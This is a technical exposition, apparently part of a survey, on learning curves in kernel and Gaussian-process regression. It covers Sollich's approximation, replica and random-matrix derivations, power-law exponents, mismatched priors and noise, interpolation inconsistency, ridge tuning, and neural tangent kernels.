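The oldest route to these equations is an argument that Sollich published in 1999 for matched students and later extended to mismatched ones. It starts from what the student does not know. After n examples, the student's uncertainty about the coefficients v_i is a covariance matrix G, and for a matched student the average error E is the trace of G, the sum of its diagonal entries. Let φ be the column of mode values φ_i(x) at a new random input x. Observing a label there changes G to

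G − Gφφᵀ G/(σ² + φᵀGφ).

This step is exact. The difficulty is to average the fraction, because φ appears both above and below the line. Sollich averages the numerator and the denominator separately. Since different modes are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, the average of φᵀGφ over x is the trace of G, which is E. The error therefore falls by about

Tr G²/(σ² + E)

with each new example.

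The trace of G² is a new unknown. To eliminate it, Sollich adds a constant u to every diagonal entry of the inverse of G. The rate at which the trace of G changes with u is then minus the trace of G². With n treated as a continuous variable, the result is a differential equation in n and u, and its solution at u = 0 is

E = Σ 1/(1/λ_i + n/(σ² + E)).

E appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it self-consistently. Substituting κ = (σ² + E)/n gives the equation for κ above.

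The solution can be understood in terms of precision, which is one over the variance and adds across independent sources. The prior gives coefficient i a precision of 1/λ_i, and the data add n/(σ² + E), the same amount for every mode. So n random examples give as much information about each coefficient as n direct measurements of it with noise of variance σ² + E. Here σ² is the variance of the actual noise, and E comes from the unlearned part of the target, which disturbs the measurement of every mode.

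This picture also explains the multiplier. For any target, the student's estimate of coefficient i averages L_i v_i over training sets, so it falls short by (1 − L_i)v_i. Around that average it fluctuates with variance L_i²(E + σ_T²)/n. Adding up the two contributions gives

E = Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + [(E + σ_T²)/n] Σ L_i²,

and solving for E + σ_T² gives the full formula.

### Three other derivations

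*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) extended Sollich's argument to arbitrary targets and to the error in each mode, then derived the same result with the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. The derivation requires averaging the inverse of a random matrix over training sets. The inverse can be written as a Gaussian integral divided by a normalising constant Z, but Z depends on the training set, which makes the average intractable. The replica method replaces 1/Z with Z^(m−1) and lets m go to zero at the end. For positive whole numbers m, the power is a product of copies of the same integral, so one can average over the data before integrating. The calculation assumes, without rigorous justification, that all copies behave alike and that a formula found for whole numbers still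 holds at m = 0. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) extended the theory to include label noise.

In *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020) call κ the "signal capture threshold", because the student captures the target's components with eigenvalues well above κ and loses those well below it. They use random matrix theory to approximate the mean and variance of the prediction, and they bound the errors in these approximations. The variance bound is small only if the ridge is large compared with √n times the sum of the eigenvalues, so it does not cover ridgeless students.

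Their work also has a practical payoff. The formula requires the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which nobody knows exactly for a real task. But κ is approximately one over the trace of (K_S + σ²I)⁻¹, a matrix that the student already has. The test error is approximately the training error times (nκ/σ²)². Together these give an estimate of the test error from the training set alone:

n yᵀ(K_S + σ²I)⁻² y / [Tr (K_S + σ²I)⁻¹]².

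Statisticians have known this expression as generalised cross-validation since the 1970s. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, object that training error predicts very little, since a kernel matrix of full rank can fit any labels almost perfectly. This is true of training error alone, but the estimate corrects for the near-perfect fit and stays finite as the ridge and the training error both go to zero.

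Simon and colleagues gave the derivation that needs the least machinery. For a ridgeless student, the predicted coefficients are a matrix T times the true ones. The diagonal entry T_ii is the fraction of mode i that the student recovers. Removing mode i from the kernel matrix and putting it back with a standard identity gives

T_ii = λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), with κ_i = 1/(φ_iᵀ K₍ᵢ₎⁻¹ φ_i),

where φ_i is now the column of mode i's values at the n training inputs and K₍ᵢ₎ is the kernel matrix without mode i. This holds exactly for every training set. The approximation is to replace all the κ_i with one number κ. In a large system, adding or removing one mode should hardly matter, and by adding one and removing another they turn κ_i into κ_j.

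They find κ using a conservation law, which is also exact. For a ridgeless student, the diagonal entries of T sum to the trace of K_S⁻¹K_S, the n-by-n identity matrix, so their total is n whatever the kernel. A ridge lowers the total. Simon and colleagues illustrated the law with ten points on a circle, using each of the ten modes as the target in turn. The recovered fractions summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

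### Spectral bias and the exponent β

Modes with larger eigenvalues have larger L_i at every n, so the student learns them first, a tendency called spectral bias. Canatar and colleagues use this bias to compare two targets learned with the same kernel and inputs and without noise. If, at every rank, the modes up to that rank hold a larger share of the first target's variance than of the second's, the first target has the lower relative error at every n.

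To get β, suppose that λ_i falls as i^(−b) and v_i² as i^(−a), with a and b both above 1, and that there is no ridge or noise. Then L_i = 1/(1 + κi^b) drops from near 1 to near 0 around rank κ^(−1/b). The L_i must add up to n, so this rank is proportional to n, and κ is proportional to n^(−b). Two groups of modes contribute to the error:

- The modes well beyond rank n are almost entirely unlearned. Their total weight is the sum of i^(−a) from about n onwards, which is of order n^(−(a−1)).
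- Each mode well below rank n has a small unlearned fraction, κ/λ_i. Together these modes contribute κ² Σ i^(2b−a). If a − 1 < 2b, the ranks near n dominate this sum and the total is again of order n^(−(a−1)). If a − 1 > 2b, the sum converges and the total is of order n^(−2b).

Therefore β = min(a − 1, 2b). If the student's eigenvalues decay fast enough that b > (a − 1)/2, the exponent is a − 1, which depends only on the target's coefficients. Bordelon and colleagues state this result, although a − 1 appears with its sign reversed in their main text. For isotropic kernels in d dimensions, a = α_T/d and b = α_S/d, so the formula gives the same exponent as the grid theorem. The second group of modes corresponds to the leakage in the grid calculation.

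A fixed ridge σ² slows learning. Once the ridge term σ²/κ makes up most of n, κ is about σ²/n and the student learns modes only up to a rank of order n^(1/b), which divides the learning-curve exponent by b. With λ_i = 1/i² and σ² = 0.01, the ridge term reaches half of n at about n = 500.

The formula also applies to a student that is too smooth for random inputs, a case the grid theorem left in doubt. On a grid, each unlearned wave counts about twice in the error, whatever the kernel. With random inputs, the multiplier replaces this factor of two, and it tends to b as n grows if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−b). A Laplace student on a circle has b = 2, so its unlearned waves count the same as on a grid. The smoother student in Tuo and Wang's experiment, with ν = 2.8, has b = 6.6, so the formula predicts a larger error but the same exponent. This is a milder penalty than they measured, as their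 error almost stopped falling, though they recorded the largest error and not the mean square.

Eigenvalues that fall exponentially are worse. If λ_i = e^(−i), almost the whole budget goes to the first n modes and the multiplier is about n. The exponent drops from a − 1 to a − 2, so for a = 2 the error does not fall. In higher dimensions many modes have nearly equal eigenvalues and the multiplier grows more slowly. Spigler and colleagues tested a Gaussian student in six dimensions and saw no such drop in the exponent at the sizes they simulated.

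### Learning in stages

In high dimensions the kernel's eigenvalues come in large groups, and the learning curve can look like a staircase. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, the modes are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. There are d modes of degree 1, and about d^k/k! of degree k when d is large. All modes of the same degree share an eigenvalue, which is roughly proportional to one over the number of those modes.

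For d = 100 there are 100 modes of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. Take a kernel with only these three degrees and make each eigenvalue exactly one over the number of modes in its group. Without a ridge, the equation for κ gives these learned fractions:

| Training examples | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 92% | 26% |

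The student cannot learn the degree-k components until n is comparable to the number of modes of that degree, which is on the order of d^k. Bordelon and colleagues worked out the limit of large d with n proportional to d^ℓ for a whole number ℓ. Degrees below ℓ are fully learned, degrees above ℓ are not learned at all, and the error in degree ℓ eventually falls as the square of d^ℓ/n. In their simulations of kernel regression on the sphere with a neural tangent kernel, the error in each degree began to fall when n reached the number of modes in it, as predicted.

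Sollich had found the same stages earlier for inputs whose d components are each +1 or −1. Each mode is a product of components, and its degree is the number of factors. The learning curve levels off between stages at a height set by the teacher's weight on the degrees not yet learned. A separate replica calculation showed that his approximation becomes exact as d goes to infinity. It still closely matched his simulations at d = 10, where that result does not apply.

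Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the number of examples needed. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) study Gaussian inputs whose variance in the j-th direction falls as a power of j. For one family of kernels and powers below 1, they prove that the number of examples needed depends on how many directions effectively carry the variance, not on d. One measure of that number is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. With 1,000 directions and variances falling as j^(−1/2), it is about 62.

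### Two assumptions

All four derivations average over random training sets, and to do so they treat the inputs as simpler than they are.

The first assumption concerns φ_i(x_j), the value of each mode at each training input. Jacot and colleagues and Simon and colleagues assume that replacing these values with independent Gaussian variables does not change the student's average behaviour. Bordelon and colleagues make the same replacement implicitly. Taken literally, the assumption is false, because all the modes at one input are functions of that input and so cannot be independent. On a circle, for example, cos(2πx) determines cos(4πx). The individual values are not Gaussian either, since a cosine is bounded.

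The assumption differs from assuming that the inputs are Gaussian. If x is a standard Gaussian variable and one mode is the polynomial (x² − 1)/√2, the mode has mean zero and variance 1 but never falls below −0.71, so it is not Gaussian. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, make this distinction and use Gaussian inputs to find the modes. For kernels that do not change when the inputs are rotated, they propose that the modes are approximately products of such polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data. Each eigenvalue is then a product of the variances in those directions, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the degree. They prove this for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases of the kernel.

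Simon and colleagues say there is still no satisfying explanation for why treating the mode values as Gaussian gives the right answer. They point to a precedent in random matrix theory, where many properties of a large matrix depend only on the means and variances of its entries. They also note that their argument doesn't need the full Gaussian assumption. It requires only that the distribution of mode values be symmetric around zero and that quantities such as φ_iᵀK₍ᵢ₎⁻¹φ_i, which add up many terms, stay close to their averages.

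That second requirement is the self-averaging assumption. The formula uses a single κ, but each training set has its own. If κ varied a lot between training sets, the average of λ_i/(λ_i + κ) would no longer equal its value at the average κ. Canatar and colleagues derive their formula in a limit where n goes to infinity and these differences vanish. In their experiments, it described the average curve well even for a few examples, though the error still varied considerably between training sets. One can construct kernels whose error keeps varying between training sets, however large n is. Low-dimensional inputs can also break the assumptions, as some exactly solvable cases show.

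### What has been proved

*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) gives the most general proof of the formula so far. Cheng and Montanari (2022) proved it for a restricted class of modes, which includes independent Gaussian ones, and only for very smooth targets, those with finite Σ v_i²/λ_i². This condition excludes draws from a matched Gaussian process, which lie outside even the RKHS.

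Misiakiewicz and Saeed drop both restrictions. They divide the modes into a top group and a remainder. For the top group, weighted sums and quadratic combinations of the mode values must rarely stray far from their averages. The combined contribution of the remaining modes to the kernel matrix must be close to a multiple of the identity, so that it acts as an extra ridge. Given these conditions and a bound on how fast the target's moments grow, the test error for a single training set is, with high probability, close to the value the formula gives. Self-averaging therefore follows from the theorem. Misiakiewicz and Saeed also prove that generalised cross-validation tracks the true test error over a range of ridges, including zero.

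For inputs on a sphere, their bound on the relative error is never worse than about d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is a weak guarantee at moderate d. In their simulations with d = 24, where d^(−1/4) is 0.45, the measured curves followed the formula far more closely than the bound guarantees, for n from 2 to 20,000 and including several peaks.

The theorem does not cover the power-law curves derived above for ridgeless students in fixed dimension. Its bound contains a large negative power of the total of the ridge and the remaining eigenvalues, so it is useful only if that total stays away from zero. On a high-dimensional sphere it does, because the degrees not yet learned always account for a fixed share of the kernel. With λ_i = 1/i² and no ridge, the total shrinks toward zero as n grows.

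Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending to Product Kernels*, raise another objection, that the conditions on the modes are hard to check for most kernels. Their own theorems use eigenvalues almost exclusively. With n growing as a power of d, they show that the error is of the same order as

(σ_T²/n) Σ L_i² + Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i².

These are the two sums of the formula. The result holds for a family of kernels that are products over the input coordinates, including the Gaussian kernel with Gaussian inputs. It also reproduces the plateaux found on the sphere. For targets outside the RKHS, it needs a further condition, which can also be checked from the eigenvalues.

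However, their result gives only the order of the error, not the constant. It also requires Σ L_i to be much smaller than n, which excludes ridgeless students. Under this condition, the ridge accounts for nearly all the units in the budget equation, κ is close to σ²/n and the multiplier is close to 1.

For ridgeless students with random inputs in fixed dimension, the proofs in the previous section establish only the exponent, and only for some teacher-student pairs. The derivation of the constant in front still relies on the Gaussian assumption.

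## Noise and mismatched priors

In the noiseless results so far, the student's kernel had little effect on the exponent β unless the kernel was far too rough. With noisy labels, the kernel matters much more, and so does the noise level that the student assumes. No learner has a lower average error than the matched student, so its error is the natural baseline for judging a student with the wrong kernel or noise level.

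### Why no learner beats the matched student

Fix the training data and a test input x, and let m be the posterior mean, the average of f(x) over teacher draws given that data. Suppose another learner predicts g, which can be any number computed from the data and x. Averaged over what the data leave uncertain about the target, its squared error is

E[(f(x) − g)²] = E[(f(x) − m)²] + (m − g)².

The cross term, 2(m − g) E[f(x) − m], is zero because m is the average of f(x). The first term on the right is the same for every learner, and the second is zero only when g = m. The posterior mean m is therefore the best prediction for every dataset and test input, and so also on average. When the teacher is a Gaussian process and the noise is Gaussian, the matched kernel student predicts m.

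The proof does not depend on how the learner computes g, so it also covers deep networks that learn their own features and averages of many networks. No network, however large or well trained, can therefore outperform the matched kernel student on average over targets drawn from a Gaussian process teacher.

The identity also gives the extra error from mismatch, which is the mean squared difference between a student's prediction and the matched student's. In the earlier example with one observed point, the wrong length scale added 0.03 to the student's error.

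The result concerns an average over targets, so another learner can do better on a single target. An extreme example is a program that ignores the data and always outputs that target function. If networks reliably beat a kernel student on natural data, that is consistent with the proof and implies that natural targets do not behave like draws from that student's Gaussian process. For other kinds of teacher, the posterior mean is still optimal, but it is generally no longer a kernel prediction.

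### Peaks and plateaus in high dimension

Sollich used his approximate formula and simulations to study students that share the teacher's modes but assume the wrong eigenvalues or the wrong noise level.

In his experiments with ten-dimensional binary inputs, teacher and student both had Gaussian kernels, but the student's length scale was twice the teacher's. The teacher's noise variance was 1, equal to the variance of the target itself, while the student assumed noise variances from 1 down to 0.0001. When the assumed variance was low, the learning curve had up to three overfitting peaks, where the error rose with more training data before falling again.

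Each peak belongs to one of the learning stages that appear in high dimension, when n is comparable to the number of modes of some degree ℓ. The student cannot yet learn the higher degrees, but they still contribute to the labels and act as noise when it fits degree ℓ. The effective noise is therefore σ_T² plus the teacher's variance on the higher degrees. The corresponding noise level in the student's model is σ² plus its own kernel's variance on those degrees. If this level is much too small, the student fits the effective noise as if it were a signal of degree ℓ. This increases the error most when n is close to the number of modes of that degree, because the student then has about one equation per unknown and no extra data to average out the noise.

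This is why peaks can occur even when the student knows the noise level. Suppose that the labels have no noise and the student assumes none, and that both kernels are Gaussian, with length scale √d for the teacher and 4√d for the student. The teacher puts 26% of its variance on degrees above 1, and the student's kernel puts only 0.2% there. In the limit of large d, the formula gives these errors:

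| Training examples | Matched student | Mismatched student |
|---|---|---|
| Many, but far fewer than d | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| d | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Far more than d, far fewer than d² | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| d²/2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Far more than d², far fewer than d³ | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The plateau heights depend only on the teacher, so both students have the same errors there. Sollich found that the way the error approaches each plateau does not depend on the student either. If n is c times the number of modes in the current stage and c is large, the error exceeds the plateau by about (P + σ_T²)/c, where P is the plateau's height. Label noise contributes only σ_T²/c to this excess, even for a student that fits every noisy label exactly. In high dimension the unlearned part of the student's kernel acts as a ridge, which makes the exact fit harmless between stages.

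### Plateaus in one dimension

That protection disappears in low dimension. Sollich's other experiments used inputs spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, with its ends joined. The teacher had a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and noise variance 0.1. When a Laplace student assumed less and less noise, its learning curve developed a plateau. According to the theory, the error in this range of n is roughly

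C₁σ_T² + C₂n^(−(α_T − 1)),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the student. The second term is the noiseless learning curve, and the first is a floor made of label noise. The floor lasts until the error that the student expects, from its own variance formula, falls below the noise variance that it assumes. A student with the correct noise level gets there before the floor has any effect. A ridgeless student never gets there, so its plateau is permanent.

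A ridgeless Laplace student on a line illustrates the permanent plateau. When the training inputs are close together, the student nearly joins neighbouring labels with straight lines. At a fraction u of the way across a gap, the noise in the prediction has variance [(1 − u)² + u²]σ_T², which averages to two-thirds of σ_T² over the gap. More data shortens the gaps, but each prediction still depends on only two noisy labels. The approximate formula overestimates this plateau by half, because its multiplier tends to 2, which gives σ_T². For a ridgeless Matérn student with ν = 3/2, the same formula gives 3σ_T², so fitting noise adds more error when the student is smoother.

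### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Sollich remarked that a Gaussian process with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues can fit any amount of noisy data without learning the teacher. Later work proved versions of this for random inputs in fixed dimension. In that setting, the main open question was whether a well-chosen length scale could let the student learn the teacher.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied a ridgeless student with a Laplace kernel in odd dimensions. The target is smooth and not zero everywhere, and each label has noise of +1 or −1. They showed that, with probability close to 1, the student's error stays above a positive constant as the number of training points n grows. This holds for all length scales at once, so it also holds for a length scale chosen using the data.

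The proof treats long and short length scales separately. If the length scale is at least of order n^(−1/d), the typical spacing of the inputs, the prediction varies smoothly between neighbours. Its error at each training input equals the noise there, so it is also wrong in a surrounding ball with a volume of order 1/n. The n balls together fill a fixed share of the space. If the length scale is much shorter, the prediction is a narrow spike at each training input and almost zero elsewhere, so the student fails to approximate the target. The hard part of the proof is to show that these two arguments together cover every length scale.

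*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) removed the restriction to odd dimensions and covered Matérn-type kernels with α_S between d and 3d/2, which include the Laplace kernel when d is above 2. Buchholz expects smoother kernels to be inconsistent too, but the proof method does not work for kernels with α_S of 2d or more, where the norm of the fitted function depends on the closest pair of inputs rather than the typical spacing.

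Other results cover more kernels but prove something different:

- Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, showed for a large class of kernels that the error of an exact fit cannot fall as any positive power of n. Their result also applies to very wide neural networks that fit noisy labels exactly on a sphere.
- *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) treats kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. With training inputs at fixed positions, the predictor does not converge to the target for any choice of length scale.
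- Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved that the problem extends beyond kernels. They measured smoothness with a whole family of norms, of which the kernel norm is one case, and found that a nearly smoothest exact fit keeps a constant error under all of them.

### Noisy learning rates

A student that assumes the correct noise level does keep learning, but how fast depends on its kernel. Suppose, as before, that the student's eigenvalues λ_i fall as i^(−b) and the target's squared coefficients v_i² fall as i^(−a). On a line with uniform inputs, b = α_S and a = α_T. With a fixed ridge σ², the student has learned only about m = (n/σ²)^(1/b) modes after n examples, those with nλ_i above σ². The error has two parts:

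- The target's weight on the modes beyond m is of order m^(−(a − 1)).
- Noise adds about σ_T²/n for each learned mode, or mσ_T²/n in total.

If σ² is constant, the first part falls as n^(−(a − 1)/b) and the second as n^(−(b − 1)/b). The larger part dominates at large n, which gives

β = (min(a, b) − 1)/b.

Sollich derived these exponents in one dimension. The table applies them to a Matérn teacher with ν = 3/2 (a = 4), a noise variance of 1 and 100 million examples. The two error columns show only orders of magnitude.

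| Student | b | Modes learned | Error from missed modes | Error from noise | β with noise | β without noise, on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 2 | 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 1/2 | 3 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 (matched) | 4 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 3/4 | 3 |
| Matérn, ν = 7/2 | 8 | 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 3/8 | 3 |
| Gaussian | – | a few | – | – | 0 (logarithmic) | 3 |

The Laplace student learns far too many modes and fits noise in each, while the student with ν = 7/2 learns too few. Only the matched student balances the error from noise against the error from unlearned modes.

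Without noise, all four students have the same exponent because only the order of the eigenvalues matters. A ridgeless student must fit every label with its modes, so it uses about n of them however small their eigenvalues are. With noise, the student can also attribute variation in the labels to noise, so the absolute size of each eigenvalue matters. For mode 100 in the table, the matched student has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ and needs about 10⁸ examples to learn the mode. The student with ν = 7/2 has an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁶, so it treats variation at that frequency as noise until it has been trained on about 10¹⁶ examples.

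For a Gaussian student, the eigenvalues on a line fall as exp(−ci²) for some constant c, so the number of learned modes grows only as the square root of log n. The student's error against this teacher falls as (log n)^(−3/2), which means that squaring the number of examples cuts the error by a factor of only about 2.8. Sollich warned practitioners about this case because the Gaussian kernel is a standard choice and real targets may well be rougher than the kernel implies. His simulations agreed with the predictions but covered too small a range of n to measure the exponents precisely.

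In a Gaussian process model, a wrong prior continues to matter however large n is, because infinitely many modes still have nλ_i far below σ², and the prior determines their coefficients. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence eventually becomes negligible, and the error falls as 1/n whatever the prior was.

Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets*, proved these rates without treating the mode values as Gaussian. Their theorem covers a fixed target and holds with high probability over the training inputs, as long as the modes' maximum values do not grow too quickly with rank. If the ridge is proportional to n^t, the error is of the same order as the larger of

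σ_T² n^(−(b − 1 + t)/b) and n^(−(a − 1)(1 − t)/b).

Setting t = 0 gives the result above. When the modes are bounded, t must lie between 1 − b and 1. At the lower end of this range, the noise term stops falling with n, which is the same plateau as before.

The theorem also covers targets that the student cannot fully learn, however much data it has. If the student's kernel is only positive semi-definite, part of the target may be orthogonal to every mode with a positive eigenvalue, and the error then converges to the mean square of that part. Jin and colleagues tested a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, using inputs on a circle. This kernel has no modes at odd frequencies from 3 upwards. For the target θ², where θ is the angle, these missing frequencies account for about 1.4% of the variance, and the measured error stayed constant.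 For (|θ| − π/2)², a similar target without those frequencies, the simulations agreed with the predicted exponent of 3/4.

### From noiseless to noisy rates

Real labels always contain some noise, so the noiseless exponents may not apply to them. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) worked out when they do by calculating the error in both the noiseless and noisy regimes for power-law eigenvalues and coefficients. Their calculation assumes Gaussian mode values and takes a limit that they did not fully justify, but it agreed closely with their simulations.

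Write β₀ for the noiseless exponent, min(a − 1, 2b). As long as the error is well above the noise variance, the student learns as if there were no noise and the error falls as n^(−β₀). This ends at about

n = (σ_T²)^(−1/β₀),

where the noiseless curve reaches the noise variance. After that, a student without a ridge stays on a plateau, and a student with the best possible ridge improves at the slower exponent β₀/(1 + β₀).

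The crossover point varies widely between tasks. With β₀ = 3 and a noise variance of one millionth, it comes after about 100 examples. With β₀ = 0.36 and a noise variance of 0.01, it comes after about 360,000, if the constants are of order one. Hard tasks therefore stay in the noiseless regime much longer. Their exponent also drops less when they leave it, from 0.36 to 0.26 in the second case, compared with a drop from 3 to 0.75 in the first.

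With the optimal ridge, Cui and colleagues place the start of the fully noisy regime after this crossover, at about a million examples in the first case. They considered only ridges that are pure powers of n. If one also tunes the constant multiplying the power, balancing missed modes against noise gives the noisy rate from the crossover onwards.

This result explains why Spigler and colleagues found larger exponents than the classical ones for kernel regression. They attributed the difference to typical targets being easier than worst-case ones, but Cui and colleagues traced it to noise, which the classical theory includes and the theory of Spigler and colleagues leaves out. When the noise and the decay of the coefficients are the same, the typical and worst-case rates agree.

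Cui and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the labels of real datasets. They estimated a and b from the kernel matrix and the labels, not by fitting the learning curves. For one polynomial kernel on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits labelled here as even or odd, the estimates give β₀ = 0.36. Students without a ridge showed the predicted plateaus on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. On Fashion MNIST, a single curve showed both the noiseless slope and the plateau. The evidence is weaker with an optimised ridge. The noisy slope seemed to appear on MNIST, but only the noiseless slope was visible on Fashion MNIST. On a third dataset, of superconducting materials, the two slopes were too close to tell apart.

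### How far tuning repairs a wrong prior

The ridge need not equal the noise variance. When the student has the wrong kernel, tuning the ridge can balance the error from missed modes against the error from noise. The best number of learned modes is then about n^(1/a), where the exponent depends only on the target, and learning that many requires a ridge proportional to n^(1 − b/a). In the example with a = 4, the ridge should grow as √n for the Laplace student and shrink as 1/n for the student with ν = 7/2. Substituting these ridges into the theorem of Jin and colleagues gives β = 3/4 for both, the same as for the matched student. A shrinking ridge would also reconcile Sollich's slow rates for over-smooth students with Wang and Jing's result that such students keep the optimal exponent despite noise.

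Changing the length scale can have the same effect. On a line, shortening it raises the student's high-frequency eigenvalues, which affects those modes in the same way as lowering the ridge. The student with ν = 7/2 could keep its ridge fixed and shrink its length scale as n^(−1/7).

A Gaussian student needs much stronger correction because its eigenvalues fall so fast. Dommel and Lakshmanan (2025), in *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression*, kept the length scale fixed and let the ridge shrink almost exponentially, with a penalty of exp(−n^(2/(2d + s))) on the average squared error. They proved that for targets with s derivatives, if s is large enough, the error falls at least as fast as n^(−s/(2d + s)). The logarithmic rate therefore comes from keeping the ridge at the noise level, not from the Gaussian kernel alone. Their exponent is still below the best possible one.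 For a target with eight derivatives and one-dimensional inputs, it is 0.8 against 16/17, or about 0.94, and they suspect that their bound can be improved. They also cite Eberts and Steinwart, who had earlier reached the optimal rate with a length scale that shrinks to zero.

These rules assume that one knows a, the smoothness of the target. In practice one has to tune the student from the data, often by maximising the evidence, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed labels most probable under the student's model. *Can Gaussian Process Regression Be Made Robust Against Model Mismatch?* (Sollich, 2004) analyses this tuning. According to a slide summary of the analysis, tuning the noise level, amplitude and length scale in one dimension removed the peaks and plateaus and achieved the optimal rate even though the kernel had the wrong form. For binary inputs in high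 dimension, tuning found the optimal settings whenever they existed, but learning stayed very slow when no setting of the student's kernel could match the teacher.

Tuning has other limits. Even with the best ridge, leakage can keep a student that is too rough from recovering the matched exponent. For a Matérn teacher with ν = 7/2 on a line (a = 8), a Laplace student has β₀ = 4 and can reach an exponent of at most 4/5, while the matched student reaches 7/8. If the ridge is zero, tuning the length scale does not help in the cases covered by Rakhlin and Zhai and by Buchholz. No parameter can restore modes that the kernel lacks.

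Good predictions also do not guarantee good error estimates. A ridge tuned for accuracy no longer equals the noise variance, so the student's variance formula can be badly wrong. For noiseless data and Matérn-type kernels, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) showed that when only the kernel's overall scale is fitted by maximum likelihood, this fitting keeps a student with the wrong smoothness from becoming overconfident except slowly, if at all. But *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression Is Ill-Posed* identifies cases, also with noiseless data, in which a small change in the labels can disproportionately change the tuned student's predictive distribution.

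## What a fixed kernel can and cannot learn efficiently

The theory so far assumes that the student's kernel is positive definite and does not depend on the labels. Neural networks satisfy the first assumption almost automatically. The second is far more restrictive, because for some simple families of targets no kernel chosen in advance reaches the best possible exponent.

### What positive definiteness provides

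The ridgeless student needs a strictly positive definite kernel so that K_S can be inverted, but the rest of the theory needs only a positive semidefinite one. Since λ_i is the variance of the coefficient v_i in a Gaussian process draw, it can be zero but not negative. The squared norm Σ v_i²/λ_i also works as a penalty with non-negative λ_i, provided that modes with λ_i = 0 are left out.

Because this norm is quadratic, the student is linear in the labels, so the formula for its expected error contains no labels. Some other penalties are not quadratic. *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors* (2026) considers targets of the form g(h(x)), with separate kernel norms on g and h. Each norm is quadratic, but the resulting penalty on the whole function generally is not, so the problem no longer fits in a single RKHS.

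### Tangent kernels of finite networks

Take a network and n training inputs, and let J be the matrix whose rows hold the derivatives of the output at each input with respect to every parameter. The empirical tangent kernel matrix is JJᵀ, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it. For any column of numbers a,

aᵀJJᵀa = |Jᵀa|² ≥ 0.

The tangent kernel is JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the network's training outputs with respect to its parameters, so it is positive semi-definite for every architecture and at every moment of training. It has a zero eigenvalue when the rows of J are linearly dependent, which always happens if the network has fewer parameters than training examples. If the rows are independent, a small change in the parameters can correct any pattern of training errors.

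J depends on the parameters, which change during training. In the lazy regime J barely changes, but outside it the kernel at the end of training depends on the labels. The student is then no longer linear in the labels, so the error formula fails. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) studies this drift in classifiers. It also proves that the limiting kernel of a fully connected network with bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) is strictly positive definite.

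### A network that cannot fit a hexagon

Without bias terms, strict positivity can fail. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(u, 0) for an input u. Since max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2, the network's output is

f(x) = Σ a_r max(w_r·x, 0) = ½ Σ a_r w_r·x + ½ Σ a_r |w_r·x|.

The first sum is linear in x, and the second has the same value at x and −x, so the part of f that changes sign between x and −x is linear. On a sphere, components of odd degree change sign in this way, so the network has no components of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on.

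A network whose output is always an even function plus a linear one cannot fit some labellings of just six points, whatever its width and however it was trained. One example is the corners of a regular hexagon on the unit circle, labelled +1 and −1 alternately, which are the values of cos(3θ). Opposite corners have opposite labels, so the even part must be zero at every corner and the linear part alone must match the labels. But the corner at 60° is the vector sum of the corners at 0° and 120°, which are both labelled +1, so the linear part there must equal 2, while the label is −1. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) uses the same idea in d dimensions, with more than d pairs of opposite points, to prove that the tangent kernel of this type of network is not strictly positive definite.

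Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* that the odd components vanish, and demonstrated the effect on the circle. They fitted 51 points from cos(3θ) with a network of 2,000 hidden units, training only the output weights. The network matched every point but was badly wrong between them because it used only even frequencies. If the points are equally spaced, cos(48θ) equals cos(3θ) at all 51, which is the aliasing described earlier for grids. When Basri and colleagues trained the first layer by gradient descent instead, the network did not fit even the training data.

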